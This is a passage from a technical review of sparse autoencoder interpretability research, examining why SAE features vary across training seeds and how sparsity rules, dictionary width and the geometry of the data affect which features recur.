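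Even the lower figures may overstate the agreement a second laboratory would find. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov's team and Lim's team all trained every seed on the same text in the same order. Lim and colleagues warn that this probably makes the runs easier to match. In Delisle and Tan's runs, changing the seed also changed the order by default, but their SAEs were narrower and trained on only 5 million tokens, so their results don't isolate the effect of order.

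### Which features come back

Song's finding that rare features match less well holds in these experiments too. In Gerasimov's main setting, stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent features had matches in all eight other runs and the rarest had none. Between these extremes, though, a significant number of unmatched features fired more often than features with matches in all eight.

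How often a feature fires is a poor guide to whether it will recur under a different seed. Lim and colleagues measured how well firing frequency separates stable from unstable features using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen stable feature ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5, and frequency alone scored 0.61 on Pythia 70M and 0.49 on GPT-2. The team had first removed features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, and excluding these rare features probably weakened the relationship.

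Crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, was a better predictor of recurrence. It scored 0.82 on Pythia 70M but only 0.70 on GPT-2. Crowded features recurred more often, although the team had expected every seed to find the isolated directions and to divide up crowded regions differently.

The matched features seem to be the same, at least in what they respond to. A feature in a crowded region has many similar directions around it, so it could pass the 0.7 threshold by matching the wrong one. Lim's team checked for this by comparing when the features fired. The median correlation was 0.90 between a stable feature and its best match, and at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The team did not test whether matched features have the same effect on the model.

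Stable and unstable features also tend to respond to different kinds of text. Gerasimov's team had a language model describe the features and kept the descriptions that predicted firing reasonably well. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable feature fires on words that begin with "Tor", and a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

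GPT-5 could often distinguish stable features from unstable ones by their descriptions alone. It was given 50 labelled examples of each kind, but not the meaning of the labels, and classified 100 new descriptions with 88% accuracy. Surface patterns are still an unreliable sign of instability, because they also appear in the descriptions of 11% of stable features. With five times as many stable features as unstable ones, most descriptions that mention a substring would belong to stable features.

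### Do the unstable features matter?

Seed dependence would be a much smaller problem if unstable features did nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues tested their importance by masking, or setting chosen features to zero before the SAE reconstructs the activation. They masked N random stable features in one condition and 4N random unstable features in the other, because unstable features fire less often. They then measured explained variance and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when the masked reconstruction replaced the original activation.

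Removing the stable features did substantially more damage on both measures. If anything, the comparison was biased toward more damage from the unstable features, since there were four times as many of them and, at the average firing rates, they account for about 1.6 times as many firings. The result also held when the team rescaled each damaged reconstruction to its original length, so the loss of length doesn't explain it.

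The test applies to typical features, but a few unusual ones can behave very differently. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Four other models showed a similar pattern. Across whole dictionaries, more important features were slightly more repeatable, with rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.19, so the reversal mainly affects the very top of the ranking.

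Delisle and Tan trace the apparent importance of some seed-specific features to massive activations, enormous values that some models produce in a few dimensions at a few token positions. In the middle layers they studied, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. A TopK SAE can reconstruct that direction with one feature, or with several that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. Nothing in the TopK loss favours one solution, so each seed produces a different set of features. Removing one feature from such a set upsets the cancellation and does a lot of damage, which makes the feature look important.

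When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the activations before training, the share of top-50 features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. The share for whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%. Massive activations therefore explain why the top of the ranking is so unreliable, but not why features differ across seeds in general. This matters because researchers often use this kind of ranking to choose features for a circuit.

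### A readable label does not show that a feature will recur

On average, features that recur across seeds are easier to describe. Gerasimov's team gave each feature a detection score, which measures how accurately a language model can use the feature's description to tell whether the feature fires anywhere in a text. Perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones. Paulo and Belrose also found higher scores for features that appeared in more runs.

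But many features that appeared in only one run also had good descriptions. In one of Paulo and Belrose's Pythia dictionaries, a feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. Its partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of just 0.10 to it and fired on single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the second dictionary could therefore miss an understandable feature. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair as an illustration, so it does not show how common such cases are.

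Features can have readable labels even if the language model has learned nothing, as Bricken's experiment with a shuffled one-layer model showed. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features, then judged whether highlighted tokens in a text fitted each description. The scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially in the larger models.

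In another version, Heap's team kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the input, with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. The scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the readable features in random models come from the embeddings. Even a random network receives the same vector each time the word "tasks" appears, and passes on some consistent trace of it for the SAE to find. One such feature was described as representing nouns for tasks, responsibilities and jobs, which makes it sound like a concept, but it fired on "tasks" in every top example shown for it.

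Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained models from random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, and some features fired on many different tokens yet had accurate descriptions. In the random models, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The team therefore claims only that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs have found learned features. SAEs may well find such features in trained models.

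In Gerasimov's control with an untrained GPT-2, trained and random models differed in how often their features reappeared across seeds. A team that looked only at the feature descriptions could have missed this difference.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises parts of the SAE instead of the language model. Baselines with random feature directions or random firing patterns scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Random directions drawn with a new seed would almost never match the old ones, so an SAE can score high on interpretability even when almost none of its features recur across seeds.

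### The shared seed in Gemma Scope

All Gemma Scope SAEs share one seed, so two SAEs of the same width at neighbouring layers presumably began with identical feature directions. If training only partly changes these directions, feature 500 at one layer may resemble feature 500 at the next simply because both had the same initial direction.

This is a problem for studies that track features across the layers of Gemma 2. In 2024, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov used the Hungarian algorithm to match Gemma Scope features between adjacent layers, and reported success. Paulo and Belrose think those results probably depend on the shared seed. Some real similarity is likely, since each layer adds to the residual stream without replacing it. But we can't tell from the published dictionaries how much of the match comes from the model and how much from the shared seed.

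Gerasimov's results on GPT-2 suggest that at least some of the matching between features in adjacent layers is real. Stable features were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match in the next layer. Shared starting weights are unlikely to explain this, because they should mostly help unstable features, which depend on those weights.

A simple first check for Gemma Scope is to count how often matched features have the same position in both dictionaries. If the starting weights were unrelated, this should happen about once per pair of dictionaries, whatever their width. A much higher count would point to shared starting weights. Measuring the effect properly would require retraining the dictionary for one of the two layers with a new seed and matching the features again.

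## Why the same activations allow several sets of features

Suppose a model's activations lie evenly around a circle of radius one, and an SAE has three features to describe them but may use only one at a time. Its best dictionary has directions 120 degrees apart, so that no point is more than 60 degrees from the nearest one. The mean squared error is then

$$\frac{3}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/3}^{\pi/3}\sin^2\theta\,d\theta=\frac{1}{2}-\frac{3\sqrt{3}}{8\pi}\approx 0.29$$

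The sum is the same wherever the first direction points, so every rotation of the dictionary has the same error. After a 60-degree rotation, no new direction has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any old one. Two runs could therefore both reach the lowest possible loss without sharing any features. These two dictionaries would still have a perfect PW-MCC score, because each new direction is opposite an old one and the measure ignores signs.

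Most rotations break fewer matches. Two directions match at the 0.7 threshold if they are less than about 46 degrees apart, and here each rotated direction is at most 60 degrees from the nearest old one. About three in four random rotations would leave all three features matched.

The tie disappears if the activations have more structure. If they sit in three tight clusters 120 degrees apart, a dictionary that points at the clusters has almost no error, while the same dictionary rotated by 60 degrees has an error of about 0.75. Seed dependence can therefore come from the shape of the data as well as from training.

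### Stuck runs and tied runs

Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the non-convexity of the SAE loss. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so a point halfway between two solutions is never worse than both. The SAE loss doesn't have this shape. Swapping the first two directions in the circle example leaves the error at 0.29. But halfway between the original and swapped dictionaries, those two directions coincide, which leaves only two distinct directions and raises the error to 0.5. Training moves downhill from a random start, so different starts can end in different low points.

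Non-convexity alone does little to explain why the same activations allow several sets of features. Reordering the features leaves the loss unchanged, which is enough to make the loss non-convex, but the features themselves stay the same. Paulo and Belrose say one might have expected the different minima to share more features than they did.

A run can get stuck at a spurious minimum, a low point that isn't the lowest. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) studies this problem theoretically. Better optimization could help with it. On the circle, however, the dictionaries can differ even when every run finds a best possible one, so only a change in the objective or the data would make them agree. Some of GPT-2's features stayed unstable even after very long training. Ties between equally good dictionaries would explain this, but so would runs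 that are permanently stuck.

### When only one dictionary fits

Researchers in dictionary learning, the older field that SAEs draw on, have found conditions that rule out ties. Song and colleagues use one called the spark condition. A dictionary meets it at sparsity k if no two different lists of strengths, each with at most k nonzero entries, produce the same activation. Equivalently, any 2k of the dictionary's directions must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The spark is the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of directions, so it must be larger than 2k.

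The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) fail this test at k = 2. The three are linearly dependent but no two of them are, so the spark is 3, and the activation (3, 4) has two descriptions, as the first section showed. The circle fails in the same way. If two of its three features may be active, every point can be reconstructed exactly at any rotation. Perfect reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that the features are unique.

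Once the dictionary is known, the spark condition uniquely determines the feature strengths. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (Song et al., 2025) points out that recovering the dictionary itself requires strong structural assumptions, even without noise. The paper adapts a 2015 theorem by Hillar and Sommer to show when recovery is possible. Suppose two dictionaries of width F both meet the spark condition and both reconstruct the same data exactly with at most k active features. If the data contain a rich enough set of feature combinations, the dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scaling of their features.

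Song and colleagues also show that a TopK SAE meets the spark condition if its encoder passes a round-trip test, in which it receives an activation built from any k features and returns exactly the strengths used to build it. The encoder could not pass this test if two different lists of strengths produced the same activation, because it returns only one list for each input.

| Assumption | Does it hold for a TopK SAE on a real language model? |
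|---|---|
| At most k features are active | Yes for the SAE, by design. The model itself may use a different number on each token. |
| Reconstruction is exact | No. With 64 active features, the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues explain about 89% of the variance. |
| The encoder passes the round-trip test | Researchers can check this approximately. Choi's synthetic tests found sizeable encoder errors even with nearly perfect directions. |
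| The data contain enough combinations | Nobody can check, because this depends on the unknown process that produced the activations. |

The theorem's set of combinations has $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ members. For an SAE with 16,384 features and 64 active, that number has 363 digits. In the team's smallest test, with 16 features and three active, it is 940,800. The team recovered those features with a mean cosine similarity of 0.97 after training on only 50,000 examples, so training can succeed with far less data than the theorem assumes.

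Most SAEs can also violate the spark condition because their feature strengths cannot be negative. If the model uses both a direction and its opposite, the SAE needs a separate feature for each. These directions are linearly dependent, so the spark is 2 and the condition fails even at k = 1. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* lists such pairs among the traits that put SAEs outside the classical guarantees.

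For these reasons, Song's team treats high agreement on real models as evidence of approximate consistency, not as proof that the features are unique. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) studies what constrains the best dictionary for data in general, without assuming that sparse features generated the data.

### Too many features or too few

The result of 0.97 comes from a matched case, in which the SAE had as many features as the data. Song and colleagues also tested SAEs that were too wide or too narrow. The wide SAEs recovered the true features well but agreed less with one another, as in the earlier example with 160 learned features.

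When the SAE learned only 80 features from data with 800 true ones, the mean match to the truth fell to 0.75 and the match between runs fell to 0.60. The match to the truth was barely better than chance, at least in the version of this experiment for which the paper lists full settings. In that version, activations had only 20 dimensions and the match was 0.74. A random direction in 20 dimensions has a best match of about 0.68 among 800 others, if opposite directions count as matches.

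The shortage of learned features is worse for rare concepts. The team divided the 800 true features into ten groups and made the most common group ten times as frequent as the rarest. The number of learned features per group grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.34, so a tenfold difference in frequency produced a 22-fold difference in learned features. By that formula, the most common group gets about 36 of the 80 learned features and the rarest gets one or two.

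A single SAE can therefore have spare features for common concepts and too few for rare ones. In a larger simulation, with 400,000 true features and 1,000 learned ones, features that fired more often agreed better between runs. This is probably only part of the explanation for real models, where firing frequency predicts stability poorly. Nobody knows how many features a real model has, so it's hard to tell whether a given dictionary is too wide or too narrow.

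### Features that split, combine and absorb one another

There may be no fixed number of features to find. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). They argue that SAEs of different widths don't converge on such a set.

Small SAEs are incomplete. When Leask's team compared a GPT-2 SAE of 1,536 features with one half its size, 657 features in the larger SAE had no close counterpart in the smaller one. One of them fired on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 3.29 on inputs where this feature fired and 2.70 elsewhere. The gap was narrower for the larger SAE (2.52 and 2.23), so the smaller SAE was missing information about this phrase.

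Larger dictionaries also divide a smaller dictionary's features into more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken's team found that a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three in a wider SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

A wider SAE can also combine features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features, one for each colour and each shape, can reconstruct any coloured shape with two active features. An SAE with nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", needs only one active feature. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combinations, even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

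The same example can produce seed dependence. Suppose a TopK SAE has nine features and may use two at a time. It can keep the six basic features and fill the other three places with any three of the nine colour-shape combinations, which gives 84 different dictionaries with zero error. Adding an L1 penalty favours a single dictionary. If colour and shape are at right angles and equally strong, the penalty for a blue square is 2 when it is represented by two features but only about 1.4 when it is represented by one, so the best dictionary has all nine combinations. Those features could recur in every run and still not be the parts that the model uses.

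To test whether features are atomic, Leask's team trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

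The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these parts may not fully account for "Einstein". The meta-SAE is also an SAE, so training it with another seed might produce different parts.

Absorption is a related problem, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. An SAE may have one feature for words that start with L and another for "lion". Sparsity favours activating one feature instead of two, so the "lion" feature can come to include the direction for L, and the L feature then does not activate on "lion". *A is for Absorption* (2024) found more absorption in Gemma Scope SAEs that were wider or had fewer active features. The study also measured splitting, using classifiers that detect a word's first letter from a limited number of SAE features. Adding a second feature substantially improved detection of L but made little difference for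 N, which suggests that only the L feature had split.

SAEs trained from different seeds could absorb different words, but Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of seed dependence. Absorption increases with fewer active features and with longer training, yet both changes increased agreement between seeds. Only the effect of width is consistent with the absorption explanation, since wider SAEs absorb more and agree less across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their own SAEs, but they trained those on MLP outputs, and the existing measure had mostly been used on the residual stream.

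### Unstable features in a shared region

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that features from different runs often occupy the same region of activation space but divide it differently. They base this partly on effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of directions fills. In GPT-2, with equal numbers of features in each set, the effective rank was 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions for unstable features and about 80% for stable ones. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run also worked about as well in other runs.

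As explained two sections earlier, the main directions of one run's unstable features also capture most of the variation in another run's. The region they share is lower-rank but still large, with an effective rank of 59% to 65%, or about 450 to 500 dimensions.

The team built a synthetic model to show that a shared subspace can cause instability. It has 100 true features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 point in unrelated directions and 20 lie in one plane. Each activation is the sum of eight randomly chosen features. The spark condition therefore requires every set of 16 features to be linearly independent, and the model violates it badly because any three features in the plane are dependent. SAEs recovered the 80 features almost perfectly with every seed, but the features they learned for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time.

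That low rate doesn't quite fit the idea that runs learn different directions within the same plane. In a plane, a quarter of all directions are within the 0.7 threshold of any given one, so if another run had learned 20 random directions in the plane, a feature would have a match about 99.7% of the time. Many of the learned features must have pointed partly out of the plane.

The data also contained enough information to find the true features more accurately. The team took activations with exactly one unstable feature active, subtracted what the stable features explained, and clustered the remainders. The cluster centres were closer to the true features than the SAE's directions were, so the ambiguity in this case came at least partly from SAE training rather than from the data. However, the method requires knowing how many true features lie in the plane, and retraining the encoder around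 the improved directions did not improve reconstruction.

### Why crowded features recur

Crowded features recur across runs more often than isolated ones, which is surprising if runs divide up shared regions differently. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may contain important concepts that every run learns features for, while isolated features may arise by chance from the starting weights.

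Crowding is one of six statistics the team calculated from a single training run. The others are how often a feature fires, how strongly it fires, how much removing it worsens reconstruction, the length of its encoder vector and its encoder bias. A simple classifier using all six separated stable from unstable features in Pythia 70M with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for frequency alone. The effect on reconstruction alone scored 0.802, almost as high as crowding. The team excluded features that matched in only one of the two other runs, so these scores cover only the clearer cases.

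A developer could use such a classifier to flag doubtful features without retraining the SAE, although someone must first train SAEs with several seeds to fit the classifier. The Pythia 70M classifier scored 0.846 on Pythia 160M. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 with the statistics rescaled to suit that model and 0.414, worse than guessing, without rescaling.

Crowded features might also have matched by chance, because both dictionaries contain many closely spaced directions. Lim's team tested this by randomly rotating the second dictionary, which preserves its crowding but destroys any correspondence with the first. Crowding then predicted the best matches no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.501.

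The team also argues that matched features fire too similarly to be arbitrary neighbours in a shared subspace. The median correlation was highest, at 0.95, for the most crowded tenth of features, and was 0.87 for the most isolated. This is good evidence that the stable matches are real, but Gerasimov's explanation mainly concerns unstable features. A region of 450 dimensions also has plenty of room for isolated directions, so both findings can be right.

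### Concepts that form curves

The points in the example lie on a circle and are not made of three parts. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts in language models have a similar shape. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that activations for days, temperatures, years and colours lie along smooth curves or surfaces, which they call concept manifolds. When they gradually moved an activation from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, so the model seems to use the shape.

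An SAE can represent a curve with a small, fixed group of features that span the flat subspace containing it. Bhalla's team calls this capture and proves conditions for it. If the subspace has k dimensions, exactly k features must span it, the absolute cosine between any two features in the dictionary must be below 1/(2k − 1), and reconstruction must be accurate. An idealised decoder then recovers the curve. For a circle, k is 2, so the limit is one third, which a dictionary with several similar split features would exceed. The theorem does not determine which directions within the subspace the SAE learns.

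Alternatively, each feature can cover one stretch of the curve. These stretches may barely overlap, or many redundant features may cover the same stretch, which the team calls dilution. They trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found that reconstructing a curve took many more features than the curve had dimensions, a sign of dilution. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the final digit, so they fired on every tenth year, while others responded to the decade.

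The boundaries between tiles can be as arbitrary as the rotation of the circle dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues therefore suggest that different seeds produce different but equally valid tilings. Paulo and Belrose had raised the similar possibility that SAEs trained with different seeds might differ in how they approximate nonlinear features with straight directions.

The main experiments of Bhalla and colleagues examine how features cover curves, but they don't test whether each feature covers the same part of a curve when the seed changes. A direct test would be to train several SAEs with different seeds and compare where their features begin and end along the same curve. If the explanation is right, features for days should recur across seeds more often than features for temperature, because days form seven separate groups while temperatures form a continuous range.

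### What counts as a feature

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a complete list of what the model uses. They think of feature discovery as dividing the space into useful categories, which researchers can then divide further. Leask and colleagues, who are unsure whether canonical features exist, similarly advise trying several SAE widths and choosing the one that works best for the task.

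Song and colleagues object that researchers should not give up on consistency so easily. Their best TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of 0.82 on Pythia 160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B. They argue that even if a decomposition only needs to be useful, consistency between runs makes it more so, and that a circuit built from changing features is hard to verify. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* goes further, calling identifiability a "bare minimum" requirement because people use SAEs for steering and oversight.

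Song's scores are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the settings with the highest PW-MCC. Even then, 17% of the matched pairs in one comparison on Pythia had cosine similarities below 0.58. The team doesn't claim that every feature can be universal, and it warns that consistent features can still misrepresent the model.

Bhalla's team thinks the better unit is a geometric object that several features represent together. To find such groups of features, the team estimates which pairs tend to fire together or exclude each other after removing the influence of all the other features. This method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Similarity between feature directions did not reveal the known groups. The team calls the method a workaround, because many features respond to a mixture of things. The groups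 would also have to recur across seeds before they could replace single features as a reproducible unit.

About half of GPT-2's features recur in nearly every run, and far fewer do when the language model is untrained, so something the model learned must fix many of these directions. The purely pragmatic view has trouble explaining this. Some of the features that don't recur may correspond to true features that SAE training misses, as in Gerasimov's synthetic model, and better methods could find them. Others may come from continuous shapes with no natural parts, and if a method made every seed divide those shapes the same way, the agreement would only reflect a convention. Gerasimov's team cautions that its results do not show that every unstable feature comes from a shared subspace, and we don't yet know how many unstable features in a real model belong to each group.

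## How the sparsity rule and width change the features

In the colour-and-shape example, a TopK SAE had 84 dictionaries with zero error, and adding an L1 penalty left only one best dictionary. The rule that limits how many features are active can therefore affect how well two runs agree. But results from real models differ on which rule gives the most repeatable features.

### How each rule picks the active features

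An SAE's encoder first calculates a number for every feature, called its pre-activation, which measures how well the input fits that feature. The sparsity rule then turns most of these numbers into zeros. Suppose an SAE has four features and processes two tokens, with the pre-activations shown in the column headings:

| Rule | First token: 5, 3, 2, 0.2 | Second token: 1.5, 0.9, 0.4, −1 |
|---|---|---|
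| ReLU | 5, 3, 2, 0.2 | 1.5, 0.9, 0.4, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 1.5, 0.9, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 1, 1, 2.5 and 0.1 | 5, 3, 0, 0.2 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 |

ReLU keeps every positive number, so the sparsity comes from the L1 penalty, which pushes most pre-activations below zero during training. The penalty also weakens the features that remain active, an effect researchers call shrinkage. If a feature has true strength a and overlaps with no other, training minimises (a − z)² + αz, where z is the feature's activation and α is the weight of the penalty. The best z is a − α/2. With α = 1, a strength of 5 becomes 4.5, and anything under 0.5 becomes zero.

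*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a direct test that refitted the strengths of each SAE's active features without changing which features were active or their directions. Refitting raised the L1 SAE's strengths by nearly a quarter on average and closed 91% of its reconstruction gap, but it did not change the average strength in a TopK SAE.

Adjusting the bias can't fully solve the problem. As *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains, a ReLU feature has one threshold that determines both when it fires and the zero point from which its strength is measured. A threshold high enough to keep out noise therefore also understates real activity.

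TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations for each token. It needs no penalty, so it causes no shrinkage, but a simple token gets as many features as a complicated one. In the table, TopK keeps 0.9 on the second token but drops 2 on the first. BatchTopK keeps the b × k largest pre-activations across a batch of b tokens, so some tokens get more features than others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, note that after training, a single threshold for all features replaces the comparison within a batch.

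JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and leaves pre-activations above it unchanged. Its usual penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that ordinary gradients cannot train the thresholds, because a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the count the same. The code in *Jumping Ahead* uses an approximate gradient, computed only from pre-activations in a narrow window around the threshold. The width of that window is another setting that can differ between laboratories.

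JumpReLU SAEs can also miss their target sparsity. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports experiments with added noise in which SAEs with a target of 256 active features ended up with as few as 122, and one SAE overshot its target by 30%. TopK and BatchTopK fix the number of active features in advance. A fair comparison between SAE types therefore has to use the sparsity each SAE actually reached.

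A Gated SAE calculates two things separately, whether a feature is active and how strongly. The L1 penalty applies only to the first, which avoids shrinkage in the second. The two calculations share their directions. In the notation of *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024),

$$W^{mag}_{ij} = \exp(r_i)\,W^{gate}_{ij}$$

so each feature has only one extra number, r, to rescale its strength, plus a separate bias. The result works like JumpReLU with an adjustable zero point.

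Matryoshka SAEs change the training loss and can use any of these rules. The developer arranges the dictionary in nested groups, for instance the first 1,000 features, the first 4,000 and all 16,000, and each group has to reconstruct the activation by itself. A small group has too few features to include narrow ones, so training favours broad features early in the list and specific ones later. HierarchicalTopK instead nests by the number of active features, k, so one dictionary has to work at several values of k.

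### Why studies disagree about ReLU and TopK

Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds for ReLU and Gated SAEs than for TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU SAEs the most repeatable on GPT-2. But on two other models, Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs the most repeatable and ReLU SAEs the least.

| SAE type | Stable share, GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | Explained variance, GPT-2 | PW-MCC, Pythia 160M (Song and colleagues) | PW-MCC, Gemma 2 2B (Song and colleagues) |
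|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 81% (62 active) | 0.833 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 72% (64 active) | 0.876 | – | – |
| JumpReLU | 62% (58 active) | 0.884 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| TopK | 52% (64 active) | 0.892 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 52% (64 active) | 0.892 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | – | – | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | – | – | 0.63 | 0.58 |

To explain about 86% of the variance, a ReLU SAE needed 91 active features and a TopK SAE needed only 32. At that matched level, 76% of the ReLU features were stable, compared with 62% of the TopK features. This suggests that ReLU dictionaries don't agree only because they explain less variance. Some of ReLU's lost accuracy may also come from shrinkage, which a developer could correct by refitting the feature strengths without changing the directions.

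The two teams' ReLU dictionaries must differ in how well their features recur across runs, because the difference in metrics cannot explain the conflict by itself. If 81% of features have a match of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of runs, the average best match must be at least 0.54, which is above the 0.47 that Song's team measured for ReLU on Pythia. PW-MCC requires one-to-one pairs, which lowers the score if there are many duplicates, but Paulo and Belrose also used one-to-one pairs and still found more overlap for ReLU.

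Dead features are a likely reason. PW-MCC includes them, and a feature that never fires may stay close to its random starting direction. On Pythia, the distribution of similarity scores for Song's ReLU SAEs had a peak at zero. The team attributes this peak to dead features, and TopK had few of them. ReLU and JumpReLU also had more features that fired very rarely and matched poorly. A ReLU score of 0.47 would require about half of the dictionary to be dead, if dead pairs had an average cosine of 0.1 and all other pairs matched as well as TopK's average.

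Gerasimov's team trained dead features to reconstruct the remaining error, and only 0.3% of its ReLU features were unstable. Very few can have stayed at random directions, since random directions would almost never match across 95 other runs. Rescoring Song's dictionaries without the dead features would show how much of the conflict those features explain. One possible filter, used in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), counts a feature as alive only if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1. That study's features fell into two well-separated groups, so the exact cut-off mattered little.

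The choice of settings also favoured TopK on Pythia. Song's team tried six settings for each type and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. The best TopK setting was k = 20, the lowest value tried, and both other teams found that TopK features recur more often when k is low. The best ReLU setting was the strongest penalty tried, so a stronger one might have scored higher. This explanation works less well for Gemma, where the best ReLU penalty was in the middle of the range and the score was still far below TopK's.

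The language model could matter too, because Song's comparison shares no model with the other two. All the evidence for ReLU here comes from GPT-2, while the evidence for TopK comes from Pythia, Gemma and synthetic data. Rankings can change between models. JumpReLU, for example, was nearly last on Pythia but tied for second on Gemma. Neither layer nor dictionary width is an obvious explanation, because the layers were all near the middle of their models or somewhat later, and the GPT-2 and Pythia dictionaries had the same width.

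Training length is harder to rule out. Song's SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, half as many as Gerasimov's, and BatchTopK was still improving at the end. But more training may not help ReLU. In Song's synthetic test with 16 features, ReLU's match to the true features peaked at 0.72 and then fell to 0.63, while TopK's rose to 0.97. That test may have put ReLU at a disadvantage, because the true feature strengths came from a Gaussian distribution and could be negative, while a ReLU feature can only add a positive amount of its direction.

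### What might make TopK depend more on the seed

Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK's discontinuity makes its features less repeatable. A tiny change in the input can move a feature from kth place to just below it, which sets its activation to zero. They did not test this, and it can't be the whole explanation, because JumpReLU and Gated SAEs also switch features on and off abruptly but were more repeatable than TopK on GPT-2.

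Gerasimov and colleagues attribute their finding to the hard limit on the number of active features, because TopK and BatchTopK gave almost identical results. That comparison shows that it hardly matters whether the limit applies to each token or to a whole batch. But neither TopK nor BatchTopK has a sparsity penalty, so its absence would explain the finding equally well. ReLU, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs all have a penalty, which can break ties between dictionaries with the same reconstruction error.

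The team suggests that an L1-style term partly explains why its JumpReLU features are more stable. (*Jumping Ahead* instead penalizes the number of active features, so two SAEs called "JumpReLU" may have different objectives.) Adding a small L1 penalty to a TopK SAE, with k held fixed, would directly test the team's explanation. Features can also be stable without a penalty, since HierarchicalTopK has none and 72% of its features were stable.

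For GPT-2, there is good evidence that a penalty-based SAE gives more repeatable features than TopK, as long as few features die. JumpReLU may be the best compromise for this model. With 93 active features, it explained as much variance as TopK did with 80, and only 3.8% of its features were unstable, compared with 11.8% for TopK. Developers working with other models would have to repeat the comparison.

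### How many features should be active

In TopK SAEs, raising k makes features less repeatable but improves reconstruction. As k rose from 32 to 80 in Gerasimov's GPT-2 SAEs, the share of stable features fell from 62% to 50%, the share of unstable features rose from 5% to 12%, and explained variance rose from 86% to 90%.

Lim and colleagues found a much steeper drop on Pythia 70M, where the share of stable features fell from 64% at k = 64 to 56% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256. Dead features, which made up 69% of all features at k = 256, explain only part of the drop. Setting a separate matching threshold for each k, based on similarity between unrelated features, raised the matching rate at k = 256 to only 12.6% to 15%. The team also found almost no near-duplicates at any k.

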